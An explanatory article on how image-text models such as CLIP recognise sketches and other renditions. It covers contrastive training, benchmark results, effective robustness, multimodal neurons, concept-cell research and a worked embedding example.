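# Abstraction as an explanation of how image-text models recognise sketches and other renditions

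## Image-text models and the sketch results to be explained

An image-text model is a neural network that learns by matching images to their captions. The best-known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Given a picture and a list of possible descriptions, CLIP scores how well each description fits. It does this well for photographs and also for many pencil sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and plush toys, although OpenAI never trained it on the tests that contain these renditions. Earlier classifiers, which learned from labelled photographs, got most such renditions wrong.

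Researchers disagree about why image-text models recognise sketches. In 2021, OpenAI proposed that the highest layers of the network organise images by loose semantic ideas rather than by visual detail. Some rival accounts point to the training data, which may already have included many sketches, or enough mixed styles for the model to build shared features. Another is that models can recognise a drawing of a dog because it has the outline of a dog.

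### Training by matching pictures to captions

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be thought of as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Training adjusts the networks so that the arrows for a picture and its own caption point in roughly the same direction, while those for mismatched pictures and captions point in different directions.

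The training data are pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. At each training step, the program draws a batch of N image-caption pairs, computes an embedding for every image and every caption, and compares each image with each caption. Of these N × N comparisons, N are between an image and its own caption. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking the right text for an image out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. At that batch size, one step involves more than a billion comparisons.

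The measure of comparison is cosine similarity: scale both embeddings to length 1, multiply them number by number and add up the products. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, adjust both encoders to make the following quantity, the symmetric contrastive loss, as small as possible:

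$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of a true pair. The left fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among the N captions in the batch, and the right fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$ among the N images. The loss is symmetric because it averages over both directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a learned positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. At $\tau = 0.01$, a caption whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times its probability. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, a model that spread its probability evenly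 would have a loss of about 10.4, and one that gave nearly all of it to the correct matches would have a loss near zero.

This formula has no term for objects or styles. Encoding any property of a picture that helps to single out its caption lowers the loss. If captions of dog pictures tend to contain the word "dog", encoding the dog helps, whether it was photographed or drawn. If a caption also mentions the medium, as in "pencil sketch of a dog", encoding the medium helps too. So the loss alone gives no reason to expect a model to discard style.

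*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still describes two-encoder contrastive training on noisy web pairs as the dominant approach to general-purpose image representations. Some later models change the loss but keep the idea of pulling true pairs together and pushing the others apart. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) explains that SigLIP 2 replaces the competition among all captions in a batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of whether each image and caption belong together.

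### Layers, neurons and embeddings

CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet, an older design that slides small filters across the picture, or a vision transformer. *SeCo-SBIR* (2026), a paper on finding images by sketch, describes the steps for a transformer. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, which will represent the whole picture, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces new vectors from the ones it receives. After the last layer, a linear step called the projection converts the extra vector into the embedding.

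The best CLIP model of 2021 has 24 such layers, with vectors of 1,024 numbers, and its embedding has 768 numbers. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given picture. In a ResNet, the unit is usually one filter, applied at every position in the picture. Researchers say a neuron responds to dogs when its activation is high for pictures of dogs and low for most others. A feature in this sense can be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many neurons' activations. The high layers are the last few before the embedding.

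### Labelling a picture without training on the task

Zero-shot classification means labelling an image by choosing the class description whose text embedding lies closest to the image embedding. In OpenAI's example of sorting dogs from cats, the user writes one description for each class, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns both descriptions into embeddings, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The picture is given the class whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to its own.

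To turn similarities into probabilities one uses the same kind of fraction as in training. In the notation of *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability of class $y$ is

$$p_y = \frac{e^{\,v\cdot w_y/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,v\cdot w_j/\tau}}$$

where $v$ is the image embedding, $w_y$ is the text embedding of the description of class $y$, both at length 1, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the picture is a charcoal drawing of a terrier, its similarity to the dog description is 0.27 and its similarity to the cat description is 0.23 (invented figures). With $\tau = 0.01$ the dog gets 98 per cent of the probability and the cat 2. The drawing is not very close to either text. It only has to be closer to the right one.

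In practice, researchers write several descriptions for each class and average their embeddings. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, still used the 2021 templates and the original loss. They trained 30 combinations of large and small encoders on each of two datasets. Their main finding was that, for most image encoders, a larger text encoder raised zero-shot accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. Accuracy did not decline this way with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to the frozen image features. A zero-shot score therefore depends on both encoders, and a low one does not prove that the image encoder missed the object.

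### Three collections of renditions

A rendition is any depiction of a thing other than a photograph. The most relevant tests use classes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with another 50,000 for testing. Its makers told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet therefore contains few drawings, which makes drawings a useful test for classifiers trained only on it.

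ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To build it, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant and mistaken images by hand. They aimed for 50 sketches per class and added flipped and rotated copies where they had fewer. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) counts 50,889 images in the released set. The sketches lack colour and most natural texture. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled 12 per cent of them correctly. It labelled an Afghan hound as a mop and a stethoscope as a hook. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on a local pattern, the shaggy strands or the curve, and missed the object as a whole.

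ImageNet-R (the R is for renditions) is more varied. People can recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested how far classifiers could match this. They gathered 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr, with search words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "video game". Paid annotators and then graduate students checked the labels. They used only 200 classes because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are harder to find than others, such as strawberries, and because hardly anyone can tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. A ResNet-50, a standard classifier, misclassified 7.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs from these classes and 63.9 per cent of the renditions. ImageNet-R also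 includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two tests are not fully independent.

DomainNet can be used to train models as well as test them, unlike ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which are test sets. Peng, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected about 0.6 million images of 345 everyday categories in six styles, or domains: photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and "quickdraw". They rebuilt the quickdraw images, 500 for each category, from pen strokes recorded in an online drawing game. For the other five domains, they searched the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting" and kept an image only if two annotators agreed on it. Because every category appears in every domain, researchers can train a model on some domains and test it on another, or leave out one category in one domain only.

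### The results

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They chose this classifier because it matches the CLIP model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test photographs. They then tested both models on sets of images that differ from ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images that each model labelled correctly. It also includes the largest versions of two image-text models from 2025, Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2, with figures from *Perception Encoder* (2025).

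| Test | ResNet-101 | Best CLIP (2021) | Perception Encoder (2025) | SigLIP 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same method) | 64.3 | 70.1 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 32.6 | 72.3 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.7 | 77.1 | 92.6 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
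| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 |

The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the contrast, since that test includes only pictures that a model closely related to the ResNet-101 had already failed on. ImageNet-R has a fifth as many classes as ImageNet, and they are easier to tell apart, so CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R (88.9 per cent, against 76.2 on ImageNet) does not mean that CLIP recognises cartoons more easily than photographs.

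ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so we can directly compare a model's accuracy on the two. The ResNet-101 and CLIP are equally accurate on photographs, but on sketches the ResNet-101 loses 51 percentage points and CLIP loses 16. Any explanation of CLIP's success has to allow for that 16-point loss. The 2025 models lose eight or nine points.

Even among image-text models, those with similar accuracy on photographs can differ in accuracy on sketches. The small versions of Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, each with about 100 million parameters in the image encoder, score 78.4 and 78.2 per cent on ImageNet, but 66.1 and 68.9 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch. Their developers used different data and losses, so we can't tell what caused the gap on sketches, but the gap suggests that the details of training matter as well as the general method.

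### Effective robustness

Radford and colleagues matched their two models on ImageNet accuracy because a better classifier usually does better on everything, unusual images included. To credit a model with something special on sketches, one has to subtract what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, made this exact. For a model $f$, let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be its accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted test, such as sketches. Its effective robustness is

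$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

The baseline function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have. Taori and colleagues estimated it from models trained only on ImageNet, without special robustness training. They converted each accuracy $a$ to the logit scale, $\log(a/(1-a))$, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, and fitted a straight line to the results. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

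Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 on the shifted one, while model B scores 90 and 76. If we complete the example by assuming that the fitted line has slope 1 on the logit scale and lies 0.65 below equality, the baseline score on the shifted test is about 68 per cent for model A and about 82 for model B. Model A then has an effective robustness of about +7 points and model B of about −6. Model B gets more shifted images right than model A, but fewer than expected from its standard score.

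The ResNet-101 is a standard ImageNet model, so it should lie close to the line. If it does, its score approximates the baseline for a model with 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch is about 35 points. The same subtraction gives 51 points for ImageNet-R, but this figure is rougher because the proper baseline uses photographs of the same 200 classes, on which the two models may not have equal accuracy.

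Some models had large scores of this kind before CLIP. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R among models with extra training data. The leading group included networks that had learned from a billion Instagram images, which were labelled with hashtags rather than full captions and may have included renditions. Other networks with a great deal of extra data, including several that learned from a set of 100 million images, scored close to zero or below it, so more pictures are evidently not enough. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports more generally that, on shifts of this kind, a larger or smaller sample from the same source changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

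An experiment by Radford and colleagues helps to locate the source of CLIP's advantage. They froze the image encoder and replaced the text descriptions with a new classifier, fitted to the image features using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4 per cent, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Averaged over seven shifted tests, nearly all of the effective robustness disappeared, partly because a model with 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet is expected to score higher on those tests. The new classifier still scored about 84 per cent on ImageNet-R and 57 on ImageNet-Sketch, more than twice the ResNet-101's scores. Most of what CLIP needs to label a drawing therefore seems to be in the image features, which were learned by training against text, and the text descriptions add a few points.

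CLIP does not recognise every kind of drawing well. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP is 88 per cent accurate, while people are 99.75 per cent accurate. OpenAI cites this as an example of CLIP generalising poorly to images its training data did not cover.

The comparison with the ResNet-101 does not show which difference is responsible, because CLIP differs from it in almost every respect, including the design of the network, the number and kind of training pictures, and the use of captions instead of fixed labels. Radford and colleagues left open whether the cause was the large and diverse dataset, learning from language or the zero-shot method. An explanation must identify what in the model or its training places a black-and-white line drawing closer to the right words than to 999 wrong ones.

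## The case for abstraction: neurons that respond to one idea in many forms

In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI researchers reported that some individual neurons near the top of its image encoder respond to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and in pictures of its written name. They called these multimodal neurons. They concluded that CLIP's highest layers organise images as a "loose semantic collection of ideas", and that this simply explains both the model's versatility and the compactness of its representation. They called this mechanism abstraction and suggested that brains may use it too.

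"Semantic" here means that two images count as similar when they are about the same thing, even if they look different. The collection is loose because the ideas overlap, so a neuron for a politician also responds, more weakly, to the politician's colleagues. Versatility includes recognising renditions, since OpenAI introduced the finding by pointing to CLIP's results on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI gave no measure of compactness, and the closest evidence is that a classifier can perform surprisingly well with a handful of neurons per class.

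### How to find out what a neuron responds to

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) give the full account in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on a mid-sized ResNet, RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons in that layer. The CLIP model that scored 60 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch is a different model, a vision transformer. Goh and colleagues report multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size, but they had trouble getting feature visualisation, one of their main tools, to work on the largest.

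In feature visualisation, a program changes the pixels of an image step by step, each time in the direction that raises the neuron's activation, until the image shows something that the neuron responds to strongly. This works badly for a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words alike, because the image becomes a jumble of all of them or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces. They first trained a simple classifier on a lower layer to tell images of the theme from ordinary pictures, and then looked for the image $x$ that maximises

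$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in an intermediate layer, $f$ is the rest of the computation up to the neuron, $w$ holds the classifier's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is the neuron's own activation. The second adds up the evidence for the theme, weighting each intermediate activation by its influence on the neuron, so a facial feature counts only if it also drives the neuron. The resulting pictures are vivid but weak evidence by themselves, because the procedure pushes the image towards a face whenever the theme is faces.

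The other methods use real inputs. The researchers ran a large set of images through the model and looked at those that activated each neuron most. They also drew English words as pictures and ranked them by how strongly they activated each neuron. Only the image encoder processes these pictures, so a neuron that responds to the word "spider" shows that the image encoder has learned to recognise written words.

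The top images show only how a neuron behaves at its most active. To see the full range, Goh and colleagues divided it into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the most positive, and drew a fixed number of images for each interval from a set that matched CLIP's training data. Filling the extreme intervals could take searching through millions of images. A person then sorted the chosen images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The sorted images show the share of each category at each level of activation.

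Goh and colleagues point out that the labelled ranges measure a neuron's precision but not its recall. They show how often a strongly activating image depicts the subject, but not how many images of the subject the neuron misses, because those images are hard to find among the huge number with activations near zero. This is a serious limit for sketches, because a neuron that failed to respond to half of all drawings of its subject could still look perfectly selective.

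### Neurons for characters, people, places and feelings

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things that each made sense separately. They could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. However, an interpretable neuron need not be multimodal. A neuron that detects words ending in "-ing" is easy to interpret but has nothing to do with sketches. Goh and colleagues do not report what share of neurons respond to photographs, drawings and words alike.

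The best-known example is the Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in RN50x4, which Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh noticed among the top-activating images. It responds to photographs of people in the costume and of real spiders, to comics and drawings of the character, to spider-themed icons and to the written word "spider". A photograph of a spider and a drawing of a masked man have little in common in shape or texture, but a name and a story connect them. This makes the neuron the most persuasive single case for abstraction.

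The researchers examined a Donald Trump neuron more systematically, labelling about 650 images across its range of activations. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. (Neuron activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve, on which 30 standard deviations would be practically impossible.) The neuron responds to effigies of Trump, caricatures of him in many media, and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. To compare people in a similar setting, the researchers searched Google Images for various public figures "giving a speech at a microphone". Images of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, activated the neuron more weakly than images of Trump did, while images of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed its activation below zero.

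Other neurons respond to emotions or places. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the written word "joy". A surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden. By a fairly conservative estimate, about 4 per cent of the neurons are regional, responding to a region's city names, architecture, clothing and wildlife. Many also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled world map.

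One regional neuron shows why it matters to examine the whole range of a neuron's activations. It responds to the word "Ghana", and the researchers labelled more than 400 images for it. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, while the much more common medium-strength activations mostly had to do with people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would call this a neuron for a country, even though it seems to respond to people's appearance most of the time.

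Later studies have found similar features. Ghiasi and colleagues (2022), cited in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), identified CLIP features that respond to ideas such as death and music in images that look nothing alike. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that most features of a CLIP variant with sparse activations respond to matching words and images. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found multimodal neurons in models that combine an image encoder with a language model, alongside neurons that respond only to images or only to text.

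### A few neurons for many classes

Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse linear classifier to ImageNet to see how CLIP's neurons could support classification. The classifier used an average of only three neurons per class, out of about 2,560. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 56.4 per cent of images, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5 per cent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. This result is the study's best support for the claim of compactness, because it shows that single neurons carry a good deal of information about object classes.

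The weights of this classifier also grouped related classes by neuron. One dog neuron gave evidence for the Siberian husky, the papillon and the cocker spaniel, and another neuron did the same for guitars, violins and banjos. The groups roughly follow the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes, in which a Labrador is a canine and a canine is a mammal, although that hierarchy was not part of CLIP's training. Some groups were less conventional, such as a set of classes related to water.

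In zero-shot classification the weights come from the text description instead. Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives to an image and a text as

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ is the list of neuron activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. For a given description, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is a list with one weight per neuron, which shows how much each neuron counts for or against that description. The authors call the approximation "somewhat extreme", since it ignores where in the picture each neuron is active.

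They applied it to phrases such as "I am feeling jealous". English has far more words for emotions than this layer has emotion neurons, so the model represents the other emotions by combining neurons. Jealousy was success plus grumpiness, boredom was relaxation plus grumpiness, and surprise was celebration plus shock. These combinations look tidy partly because the researchers named the neurons and removed by hand those that responded to pairs of letters. In one causal check, they took the neuron with the largest weight for each emotion shown and artificially raised its activation while the model processed a blank image. The score for the emotion word went up, so these neurons can influence the model's answer. The researchers did not run this check with drawings of objects.

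### Why captions might produce such neurons

Goh and colleagues also explain why an image encoder would develop such features. Language models learn "topic" features, which are active for words on a common subject even when the words look nothing alike. CLIP's training rewards agreement between image and caption embeddings. If the text encoder has a feature for a topic and the image encoder has no counterpart, their embeddings cannot agree on that topic. So either the text encoder loses the feature or the image encoder develops a visual version. A visual version is often useful because caption writers draw on cultural knowledge. For example, the caption of a photograph taken in a stadium will probably name the sport and may name the players.

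"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes this as a kind of "inverse grounding". Researchers often hope to ground language models by connecting words to perception. Here the vision model learns more abstract features through its connection to language.

Some evidence for abstraction comes from the image encoder's responses to pictures of words. Once the average response is subtracted, a word's nearest neighbours tend to be related to it in meaning. For "Jesus" they include "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and for "xbox" they include "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". The neighbours of "France" are more mixed, and include "French" and "Paris" but also "Francis", "Les" and "Des". The word-embedding arithmetic in which king minus man plus woman gives queen also sometimes works with pictures of words, provided one first masks the neurons that track spelling. The image encoder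 has also picked up prejudices familiar from text. For the word "Terrorist", the closest match that did not contain "terror" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

OpenAI's CLIP team also had an earlier version of the model, which learned to predict the words of a caption in order instead of matching captions to images. Its features looked similar, which suggests that the captions matter more than the particular loss. The features could still come from the images, and ruling that out would require a network trained on the same images without captions. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vision models may contain multimodal neurons that nobody has found.

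The argument has two gaps as an explanation of how models recognise sketches. It implies that information about topics should reach the image embedding, but that information could be spread over hundreds of neurons, so the argument does not predict a separate neuron for Spider-Man. It also applies to style as much as to subject, since captions mention both.

### The comparison with concept cells

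The idea of a multimodal neuron comes from neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response.

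The researchers recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a few cells whose signals could not be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing more consistently than chance would explain. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to the letters of her name. It did not respond to other drawings or to other people dressed as Catwoman. Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for it. This unit seems to have responded to what the patient believed the building was, although buildings that people confuse also tend to look alike. Its response to the words "Sydney Opera" is harder to explain by appearance.

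Such cells, now usually called concept cells, are a minority even among selective ones. Only eight of the 132 responsive units in 2005 responded to both a person or thing and its written name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found a larger share in 17 patients. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, 86 (27 per cent) also responded to the written name. The share was 43 per cent in the amygdala and 12 per cent in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area.

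*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises a more direct challenge about what these cells respond to. The researchers showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and found 102 cells that responded to more than one celebrity. To test whether these celebrities looked alike, they mapped the photographs by visual similarity, using the activations of a face-recognition network that had no other information about the people. For 42 of the 102 cells, the celebrities lay together in one region of the map. Some cells' responses also followed conceptual association, such as that between Bill and Hillary Clinton. Of the 62 cells that the researchers could test for both visual likeness and association, 16 followed only likeness, 6 only association, 21 both and 19 neither.

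The same group obtained a similar result with objects. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) used 500 ImageNet pictures from 50 categories and found that 45 of 82 cells with several preferred categories responded to categories that looked alike. One image in the "apple" category, an indoor scene with pictures of apples, lay closer on the map to the chair images than to the other apple images. A cell that responded to chairs also responded to this image. A later study, *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, repeats the approach with a map built from activity in the visual cortex.

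In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) dispute this reading. They object that the face study showed each picture only once and used a weak threshold of two standard deviations, whereas the 2005 study had required five above baseline, so many responses could be false positives. They add that cells selective for one person responded after 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception and more typical of memory. But the cells that followed visual likeness responded after only 264 milliseconds, and Cao and colleagues found the same types of cell in a public dataset from other recordings. The harder problem is that people also judge similar-looking celebrities to be more closely associated, which makes it difficult to separate the two accounts with photographs of faces.

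There is better agreement that these cells ignore some kinds of context. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, had patients learn pairs of stories about the same person or place. Of 33 units that responded to one of these people or places, only one responded differently depending on the story.

Neither of the two studies by Cao's group included drawings, so the recordings show which subjects a cell groups together but not whether it would respond to a sketch of them. They still weaken the analogy between these cells and CLIP's neurons as an argument for abstraction. If many selective cells in the human brain group things partly by appearance, a neuron in CLIP could resemble them and still depend on appearance.

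CLIP's neurons also differ from the human cells in their associations. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in the television series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. They attribute this link to personal experience, and they place orderly categories of knowledge elsewhere, in the neocortex. CLIP has a neuron for *Friends* as a whole, which responds to Aniston among other things, and its dog and bird neurons fall into a rough hierarchy. On their account, CLIP's neurons look more like general knowledge than like the concept cells OpenAI compared them to. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) gives some support for a likeness at a coarser level. Models such as CLIP explained brain scans of the hippocampus better than purely visual models did, but these scans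 cannot pick out single cells.

### From neurons to sketches

Goh and colleagues illustrate what is new about CLIP by comparing its Spider-Man neuron with neuron 483 of Inception v1, an older image classifier. Neuron 483 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. However, the two networks also differ in design, size, training data and training task, and neuron 483 responds to faces in general rather than to a particular character. Inception v1 was trained on ImageNet, so its neuron may fail to respond to drawings simply because the network saw hardly any. Training data may also help explain why CLIP's Trump neuron responds to caricatures. The labelled images for that neuron came from a set that matched CLIP's training data, so CLIP may have trained on caricatures, which would make the response less surprising.

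The layer that contains the Spider-Man neuron also contains neurons that respond to art styles, colours, watermarks and signs of digital editing, and others that respond to strings of letters regardless of meaning. CLIP's high layers therefore keep some visual detail as well as the subject. This is compatible with the layers representing an image as a loose collection of ideas, if "watercolour" counts as an idea, but it rules out the stronger claim that the last layers represent a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog identically. If abstraction explains the sketch results, it must do so even though these layers still represent style.

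Many things that CLIP recognises have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron, and San Francisco did not break down neatly into ideas such as "California" and "city". They believe the model encodes the information some other way, perhaps as a direction across many neurons. The vast majority of people whom CLIP recognises also have no dedicated neuron. So when CLIP correctly labels a sketch of a stethoscope, we cannot assume that a stethoscope neuron was responsible, and a catalogue of striking neurons may leave out most of what the model uses.

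"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" cautions that the term "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into its findings, and suggests thinking of these neurons as a visual version of topic features. The difference matters for sketches because a topic neuron for breakfast might respond to a toaster, a fried egg and the word "morning", which is useful for matching captions but doesn't tell a toaster from an egg. To do well on ImageNet-Sketch, a model also needs finer distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog.

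Some neurons group things for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. They suspect that the responses began with a superficial overlap, here in spelling, and then spread to the separate subjects, though they could not rule out coincidence. Because the model also reads text, a written label on an object can lead it to misclassify the object.

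The largest gap is that Goh and colleagues did not test whether multimodal neurons produce CLIP's accuracy on sketches. A direct test would switch these neurons off and compare the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch with the drop on photographs, and with the effect of switching off an equal number of other neurons. Their sparse classifier used ImageNet photographs, and their causal check used a blank image and emotion words. The nearest later result comes from a different kind of model, a language model connected to an image encoder. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) found similar neurons in such a model, and that disabling them changed its captions.

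## How abstraction would let a model label a sketch

If abstraction explains CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, the image encoder must detect some of the same class features in a sketch of a dog as in a photograph of one, and the text encoder must turn the class description into a vector that gives weight to those features. The sketch's embedding then has a higher cosine similarity to this vector than to the vector for any other class, so the model labels the sketch "dog". A neuron that responds to dogs in both photographs and drawings does not produce this label by itself.

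*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* treats each training step as a new classification test, in which every caption in the batch defines a class containing one picture. Captions about dogs come with photos in some batches and cartoons in others, so the loss is lower if the model matches text about dogs to features that both kinds of picture share.

### Dropping the style or setting it aside

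This mechanism could work whether or not the high layers keep information about style. They might discard it, so that a photograph and a sketch of the same dog have nearly the same embedding, which makes the representation style-invariant. Or they might keep it along directions that do not affect which class is chosen, which makes the representation style-separable. A program could then tell from the embedding that the picture is a sketch, and "dog" would still be the closest class.

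OpenAI's phrase "loose semantic collection of ideas" does not make clear which of these its researchers meant, but CLIP's neurons for art styles are evidence against strict invariance.

Neuroscientists draw the same distinction. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) separate invariance, where a system discards information other than the object's identity, from factorisation, where it keeps that information in directions of its own. They call identity and the other information entangled when the two share directions. To test whether the difference matters, they used recordings from two visual areas of the monkey brain. They rotated the data mathematically so that the differences between objects overlapped more with the differences among pictures of one object, while the degree of invariance stayed the same. A classifier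 then identified objects much less accurately from the rotated data.

Both readings count as abstraction under the definition in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). A variable is abstract in this sense if a linear classifier that learned it under some conditions also works under conditions absent from its training. Tight clusters, one for each value of the variable, pass this test. Points at the corners of a square also pass, with one variable changing along the width and the other along the height, and this arrangement preserves both variables.

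### A worked example

Take embeddings of only three numbers, for "dog", "cat" and style, where +1 means photograph and −1 means sketch. The figures are invented.

| Item | Vector | Cosine with text "dog" (1, 0, 0) | Cosine with text "cat" (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Sketch of a dog | (1, 0, −1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Photograph of a cat | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
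| Sketch of a dog, with a leak | (1, 1.2, −1) | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The photograph and the sketch of the dog have a cosine similarity of 0, because the products of their vectors' entries are 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0. The photographs of the dog and the cat have a similarity of 0.5, so sorting the pictures by similarity would put the two photographs together and leave the sketch out. The sketch still gets the correct label, by 0.71 to 0, because the text vectors have a zero in the style position, so style adds nothing to either score. A model can therefore carry a label over from photographs to sketches without grouping its images by concept.

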